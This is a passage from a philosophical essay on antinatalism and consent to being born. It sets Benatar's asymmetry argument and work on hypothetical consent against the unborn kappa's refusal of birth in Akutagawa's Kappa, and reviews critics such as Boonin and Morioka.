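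Pruss argues more successfully against a different restriction, which lets parents consent only to what affects their child before it is old enough to decide for itself. If a couple learned that any child of theirs would have an ordinary early childhood and die painlessly at four, this restriction would permit them to have a child, although it forbade this before they found out. Pruss rightly finds this absurd. However, Shiffrin's argument does not depend on the restriction, since a three-year-old's broken arm is also a harm.

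The philosopher David DeGrazia offers another reply, distinguishing between imposing harm on someone and exposing them to it. Parents bring a child into a world where it may meet influenza and heartbreak, along with much that is good, but they do not inflict those harms themselves. The idea of exposure fits Wealthy better than Singh's guide, since Wealthy tries not to hit anyone while the guide deliberately shocks everyone. But Unlucky has a grievance even though Wealthy only exposed him to falling gold, so the distinction may reduce the parents' responsibility without removing it.

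Magnusson surveys these and other recent replies, including Shiffrin's idea of compensation and the proposal that parents can do enough by keeping the harm low. He judges them weaker than they first appear. Another defence, *Future People as Future Victims*, forthcoming in Moral Philosophy and Politics, revises Shiffrin's argument to answer its critics. It also uses the revised argument as a basis for longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

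Some antinatalists prefer not to rely on consent. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, call the argument from lack of consent "complicated" and favor another. They hold that reproduction gives people's lives a purpose only because adults manipulate children into thinking so before the children can form their own ideas. If this is even partly true, it weakens the most natural evidence for hypothetical consent, that most people say they are glad to be alive. Parents who cite their daughter's contentment as evidence brought her up to be contented. Still, every conviction has a history, including the conviction that life is bad, and a happy upbringing is hardly a reason to discount someone's happiness.

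### Why staying alive is not agreeing

Political philosophers have dealt with a similar problem, since states expect obedience from citizens who never explicitly agreed to obey. Some have answered that these citizens consented in another way, and Nagato tests whether the same answers work for birth.

Tacit consent is actual consent given without words. For example, if a student takes a classmate's eraser in full view and the classmate doesn't object, the classmate has probably agreed to the loan. John Locke held that anyone who lives in a country or enjoys property there has tacitly consented to its laws. Nagato sees Locke's argument in a common retort to antinatalists, that they would not still be alive if they really objected to being born.

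The retort fails for the same reasons as Locke's argument. Staying in a country shows little about consent if leaving is impossible or ruinously expensive, and killing oneself is likewise extremely hard. Choosing to stay is also different from having chosen to come. Samuel can willingly live and enjoy his life in Mumbai without having agreed to be born.

Hypothetical consent has a proper use in politics as a test of rules. Nagato's example is a scheme that would secretly give the highest taxpayers a vaccine first. People can ask whether they would accept the scheme if they set aside their own age and income. If they could not, something is wrong with it. But this test gives nobody a new right or duty. A court would not hold someone to a contract she would have signed but did not.

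Nagato concludes that parents may use the test before they have a child, to ask whether reasonable people could accept a rule for having children. They cannot use it afterwards to silence the child. He thinks Shiffrin and Singh do not separate these two uses clearly enough. If Samuel complains that he never gave his parents permission, they cannot rebut him by saying that a reasonable person would have given it, though this does not prove his complaint just. As far as consent goes, Nagato finds no duty to be glad of one's birth or to refrain from blaming one's parents.

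### What Bag would have guessed

Shiffrin, Singh and Weinberg write about human births, but their arguments can be applied to Akutagawa's scene. Suppose the unborn kappa could not speak and Bag had to guess its answer. All the kappa he knew had agreed to be born, if their fathers kept to the custom of asking, so he would have had good reason to presume that his child would agree too, but he would have been wrong. The child's refusal illustrates Shiffrin's fourth reason, that a general presumption takes no account of the person who will live the life.

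One refusal does not show that the presumption is usually wrong. Nakagawa argues that one person's wish not to have been born does not support a general verdict on birth, just as one person's gladness does not give anyone else permission to have children. He suggests treating the wish as a risk, since anyone who is born may come to feel it. Parents who accept this would have to weigh a small or moderate chance of creating someone who would have refused.

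Weinberg's test might also have misled Bag. He has lived with his illness, works as a fisherman and has friends. He could sensibly decide that it would not be irrational to be born with the same prospects, while his child could just as sensibly decline them. Both answers pass a test of what is not irrational, so Bag could not use it to predict which one his child would give. Nor does anyone in the hut examine the child's reasons. The midwife respects the kappa's refusal, just as a patient may refuse a good operation for a bad reason. Hypothetical consent based on what a reasonable person would choose cannot allow for such a refusal, because it replaces the child with someone who always chooses sensibly.

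Even a real answer means little if the person giving it doesn't know what the question involves. Bag tells his child only to think carefully. The child knows about Bag's illness but doesn't say how likely it is to develop the illness too, or how badly the illness has affected Bag. Nor does the child mention the law for slaughtering unemployed workers, or anything a kappa might enjoy. The child would probably refuse if its father described only the law and agree if he described only the pleasures, so whoever informs the child could largely decide its answer.

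Parents who imagine their child's answer have to decide how much the imagined child knows. A child who knows only the odds may well accept a life that is likely to go well. The poet Tok might have refused if he had known his whole future, since it included his suicide, while a luckier kappa would have had nothing to fear. Parents know only the odds, so they can claim at most that the child would have accepted the risk, not that it would have chosen the life it actually gets.

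## How does the child's refusal compare with Benatar's case against birth?

No critic seems to have compared the birth scene with the work of David Benatar, the South African philosopher whose *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) is the best-known defence of antinatalism. Morioka discusses both in *What Is Antinatalism?* but does not connect them. Benatar's argument can be applied to the scene because it covers every being that can feel pain, which would include kappa.

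### Four judgements and a pinprick

Benatar's asymmetry argument rests on four judgements, which Benatar (2012), in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restated for his critics:

- Pain is bad when it is present.
- Pleasure is good when it is present.
- Absent pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence.
- Absent pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Suppose a woman lives for eighty years in perfect happiness, except that she once pricks her finger on a needle. Benatar compares her life with her never having existed, considering the pain and the pleasure separately.

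| | She lives | She never exists | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pinprick | Bad | No pain: good | Never existing |
| Eighty years of pleasure | Good | No pleasure, but nobody is deprived: not bad | Neither |

Benatar concludes that coming into existence harmed her, because the comparison of pain favours never existing and the comparison of pleasure favours neither. He rejects the sum most people would do, in which eighty happy years far outweigh a pinprick. Giving her pleasure a positive number and its absence a zero already treats the pleasure as an advantage over never existing, which his fourth judgement denies.

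The harm in this example is only a pinprick, and without it there would be no harm at all. Benatar admits that the asymmetry argument does not show how great a harm it is to come into existence, and he uses a separate argument about the quality of human life for that. Campbell Brown, a critic, quotes his statement that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit", so that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. This is hard to accept, because one perfect day and eighty perfect years would then both rank equal to never existing, although the eighty years are surely better.

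Benatar defends the asymmetry by pointing to other beliefs that it explains. Most people think it is wrong to create a child who is bound to be miserable, but they don't think couples have a duty to create happy children. It makes sense to avoid having a child because the child would suffer, but it is odd to have one as a favour to the child. Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it, but nobody can regret a childless life for the sake of the child who never existed. And people grieve for those who suffer in distant countries, but not for the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

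### The child's reasons and Benatar's

The unborn kappa's fear of inheriting Bag's illness would not arise in a healthy family, but Benatar's argument would still apply there, since he holds that even a single pinprick of pain is enough to make coming into existence a harm.

The child's fear is closer to Benatar's point about risk. Any new person may suffer severe pain, assault, serious disease or an early death, and he compares having children to a game of Russian roulette in which the child is harmed if the parents lose. If the asymmetry argument is correct, the gun is fully loaded, but he thinks the game is wrong even if it is only partly loaded. Bag's child knows about one of these risks, and having healthy parents would remove that risk but not the others.

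The child's second reason is the belief, stated without argument, that kappa existence is bad. This is as general as Benatar's conclusion but may mean something different. Benatar counts the beginning of a life as a harm even for the woman with the needle, whose life is wonderful, so his asymmetry argument does not require existence to be bad in the ordinary sense. The child's belief is more like his argument about the quality of life, in which he tries to show that our lives contain much more bad than we notice.

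The child and Benatar also make different comparisons. Benatar compares existing with never existing, whereas Bag's child already exists and can avoid birth only by dying. The philosophers Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's asymmetry would make suicide better than living on in almost every case, since the dead feel no pain and miss no pleasure. Benatar replied that death may deprive the person who was alive before it of further pleasures. He also thinks that a life may be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. The asymmetry argument therefore implies that Bag should not have conceived the child, but it doesn't justify the midwife's injection.

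### If the child had said yes

Benatar's argument would still apply if the child had agreed to be born, because none of his four judgements involves consent. By agreeing, the child would have given up its complaint against Bag for letting it be born. But the pain in its life would still be bad, just as an incision still hurts a patient who agreed to the operation, and nobody would have missed the pleasure if the child had never existed.

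The child's agreement might matter more to whether Bag did wrong than to whether birth harmed the child. Benatar accepts that some acts harm people without being wrong, such as imprisoning murderers, and consent often makes a harmful act permissible. He could therefore hold that birth harmed a kappa who agreed to it and still excuse the father. He doesn't need to settle this for human parents, because they never get an answer from the unborn.

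Benatar comes close to discussing consent in a reply to the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who had defended procreation partly by observing that people willingly take considerable risks. Benatar answers that they choose those risks for themselves, whereas a child has the risks of being born "thrust upon him by his parents". His reply would fail for a kappa child that agrees to be born, because that child has chosen the risks.

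Shibasaki (2022), in *Antinatalism in the 21st Century*, writes that Benatar sees each newborn as a victim forced to suffer without informed consent. That reading gives consent a larger role than Benatar does in his reply to Smilansky, where he uses it only to reject a comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* treats the asymmetry and hypothetical consent as separate arguments, and Nakagawa also sees the lack of consent as a different route to antinatalism from Benatar's.

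*Better to exist* (Baum, 2008) reports that an exchange between Benatar and a critic named Doyal centred on the "original position", the philosopher John Rawls's device for choosing fair principles by imagining people who don't know who they will be. Bag's child, by contrast, knows who its father is and refuses birth partly for that reason.

Benatar would have another reason to doubt a yes, because he thinks most people overrate their lives. He cites psychological research showing that they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future. They also get used to misfortune. Someone who loses a leg may soon report being almost as satisfied as before, although the loss is permanent. Because people judge their lives by comparison with others, they tend to overlook harms that everyone suffers. Smilansky objected that people report more happiness in the societies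 where one would expect it. Benatar replied that even if people everywhere overrate their lives, those in better conditions would still report more happiness.

An unborn kappa has no memories to improve or misfortunes to get used to, but it could still be too hopeful about the future, especially if it had learned about life from contented parents. The evidence for this kind of optimism is less secure. Another critic, Brooke Trisel, cited studies, some with Japanese participants, that cast doubt on whether people in every culture are too optimistic about their future. Benatar answered that the studies left out memory and people's satisfaction with their present lives. But expectations matter most for a child with nothing to remember.

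People can be too gloomy about life as well as too optimistic, so a refusal to be born isn't necessarily more trustworthy just because it resists the usual optimism. Bag's child knows one frightening fact about its family and has never enjoyed anything outside the womb. Benatar accepts that many people who kill themselves, including many of the young, may be acting irrationally. If so, he can't treat every negative judgement of a life as sound.

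Kojima (2020) would doubt both answers. His own intuition agrees completely with Benatar, whose book he co-translated into Japanese, but he argues in *Anti-Pro-Natalism, Agnosticism and the Value of Life* that nobody yet knows whether coming into existence is good or bad. If so, Bag's child is guessing whichever answer it gives. Kojima would let each person decide whether to have children, without encouraging it, and wants those who do to make up for the harm as far as they can.

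The child can still consent to birth or refuse it, even if its answer is a guess. Benatar's evidence gives Bag a reason to describe life honestly before he asks, but it doesn't entitle him to ignore the answer.

### Is absent pleasure really no loss?

The philosopher David Boonin tries to explain our everyday beliefs about birth while treating pain and pleasure alike. He holds that absent pain is an improvement if never existing would serve the possible person's interests better, and that absent pleasure is a loss if existing would serve them better. He also holds that it is wrong, other things being equal, to make things worse for someone who actually exists at some time. Parents who create a miserable child do this, but a couple who decline to create a happy child do not, because no child exists for whom they have made things worse. Boonin therefore allows a couple to have a "Lucky Child"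 with a million units of pleasure and a hundred of pain, but does not require them to.

Benatar replies that applying Boonin's view requires already knowing which lives are worth starting, and he would deny that the Lucky Child's is one of them. He also asks why it should be wrong to make things worse for an actual person but not wrong to pass up a chance to make things better for one. He adds that a rule about wrongdoing cannot explain beliefs that do not concern duty. If the Lucky Child's absence is a loss, the couple have a reason to regret it for the child's sake, even if they did nothing wrong.

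The complaint about knowing which lives are worth starting is the weakest of these. Boonin only has to show that people who think the Lucky Child's life is worth starting can keep their other beliefs. He doesn't have to prove them right. The point about regret is harder to answer, because Boonin's view seems to imply that the empty island is a sad place.

Morioka thinks that Boonin's principles and an objection by Magnusson both expose a weakness in Benatar's argument. Magnusson asks how absent pain can be good for someone who never exists. Benatar answers that its absence is better when judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure. If the woman's interest in avoiding the needle counts against her existence, then her interest in eighty happy years should count in favour of it, and the asymmetry disappears.

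Benatar had already answered a related objection from Skott Brill by imagining shmersons, creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He finds it bizarre to think that the absence of shmersons makes things worse, and most people would probably agree. But suppose that shmersons would instead suffer constant earache. Creating them would be cruel, yet few people feel glad on their behalf that they don't exist. This supports Magnusson's argument that if we cannot regret a possible person's missing pleasures for that person's sake, we cannot be relieved about the missing pains either.

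Another objection is that Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow even if the four judgements are correct. Thaddeus Metz argues that we would first need to know how large the goods and harms are, and Magnusson agrees. Draper, in *Benatar and Beyond* (2023), accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. Benatar replies with a comparison between Sick, who often falls ill but can recover quickly, and Healthy, who lacks this ability but never falls ill. The ability is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. Benatar thinks the pleasures of living people likewise give them no advantage over those who never exist.

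Brill objects that a quick recovery is useful only as a means to health, while pleasure is good in itself. Benatar considers this irrelevant, because nobody is deprived in either case. But as Magnusson points out, the ability to recover can at most cancel the harm of being ill. Eighty years of happiness do far more than make up for a pinprick, so the comparison with Sick leaves out most of what people value about being alive.

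### Being glad to have been born

Morioka argues against Benatar that nobody can say whether being born is better or worse than not being born. In *What Is Birth Affirmation?*, Morioka (2021) illustrates this with the bombing of Hiroshima. The crew about to drop the bomb could compare two futures, because neither had happened. A resident standing in the ruins could not correctly compare the burning city with a city at peace, because the burning city was real and changing and the other was only imagined. Birth adds a further difficulty, because a man can imagine a world without him in it, but to suppose that he had never been born, he would have to undo the process that produced the person doing the supposing.

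If Morioka is right, neither Benatar nor his opponents can show that birth makes anyone worse or better off. But his argument would also rule out comparisons we ordinarily accept. The resident of Hiroshima would surely be right to think that peace would have been better, and courts compare what happened with what would have happened whenever they award damages. Benatar could also reply that he judges both cases by the interests of the person who exists in one of them, which doesn't require anyone to imagine their own absence from within. Shimizu (2023), in *シナリオＡとシナリオＢはどこから眺められているか* ("From Where Are Scenario A and Scenario B Viewed?"), objects that Benatar has tacitly assumed a viewpoint from which someone could survey both cases equally.

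Bag's child does not have this viewpoint either. Like the bomber's crew, it faces two possible futures, so by Morioka's reasoning it could compare being born with dying in the womb. But it could not compare its existence with never having been conceived, which is the comparison Benatar's argument needs.

Morioka uses "birth affirmation" to mean being glad, from the bottom of one's heart, to have been born. Its philosophical side is his view that birth cannot be compared with its absence. Its psychological side takes two forms. In one, a person never thinks, deep down, that it would have been better not to have been born. In the other, a person can imagine a life free of their worst troubles and still does not wish they had been born into it. Morioka's example is a severely disabled person who is happy among sincere friends and carers and does not wish to have been born into a world where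 the disability was cured. People who affirm their birth need not approve of everything that has happened to them, and they can still try to improve their lives.

The two sides are meant to work together. When Morioka wishes he had never been born, he first reminds himself that the comparison makes no philosophical sense, then tries to take the wish apart instead of clinging to an alternative he can never have.

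A kappa's yes, given to its father before birth, permits the birth, whereas birth affirmation comes during life and gives nobody permission for anything. A kappa might agree to be born and never feel glad of it, while a human who was never asked may come to feel glad. Nobody can affirm another person's birth in this sense, so a mother who is glad that her son was born is affirming her decision to have him.

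Morioka does not offer such gladness as evidence that life is good, and he denies that a life with birth affirmation is better than one without it. Benatar might suspect that the gladness is only the usual optimism, but evidence that people overrate their lives therefore does not refute Morioka. For the same reason, a person's gladness does not refute Benatar, who can accept that it is sincere and still count the person's birth as a harm.

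Morioka says he has never reached birth affirmation himself and sometimes sinks into wishing he had not been born. He doesn't think everyone should try to reach it, and he thinks those who reach it may lose it again. He says he is not an antinatalist, because his wish not to have been born concerns only his own life, and not a pronatalist, because he does not necessarily think humanity should continue to have children. He sees no conflict between affirming one's own birth and opposing procreation. He suggests that a woman might spend her life campaigning against having children and become truly glad to have been born because her campaign succeeded.
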